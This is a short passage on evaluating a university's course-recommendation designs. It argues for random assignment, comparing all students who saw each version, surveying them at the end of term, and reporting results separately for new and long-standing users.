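Outcomes for accepted courses still leave out students who rejected every recommendation. The university should therefore assign the versions at random and compare all the students who saw each one. At the end of term, it could ask them whether they had passed their courses and were glad they had taken them. It should also report the results separately for new and long-standing users, because a design that helps one group and harms the other could look harmless on average.
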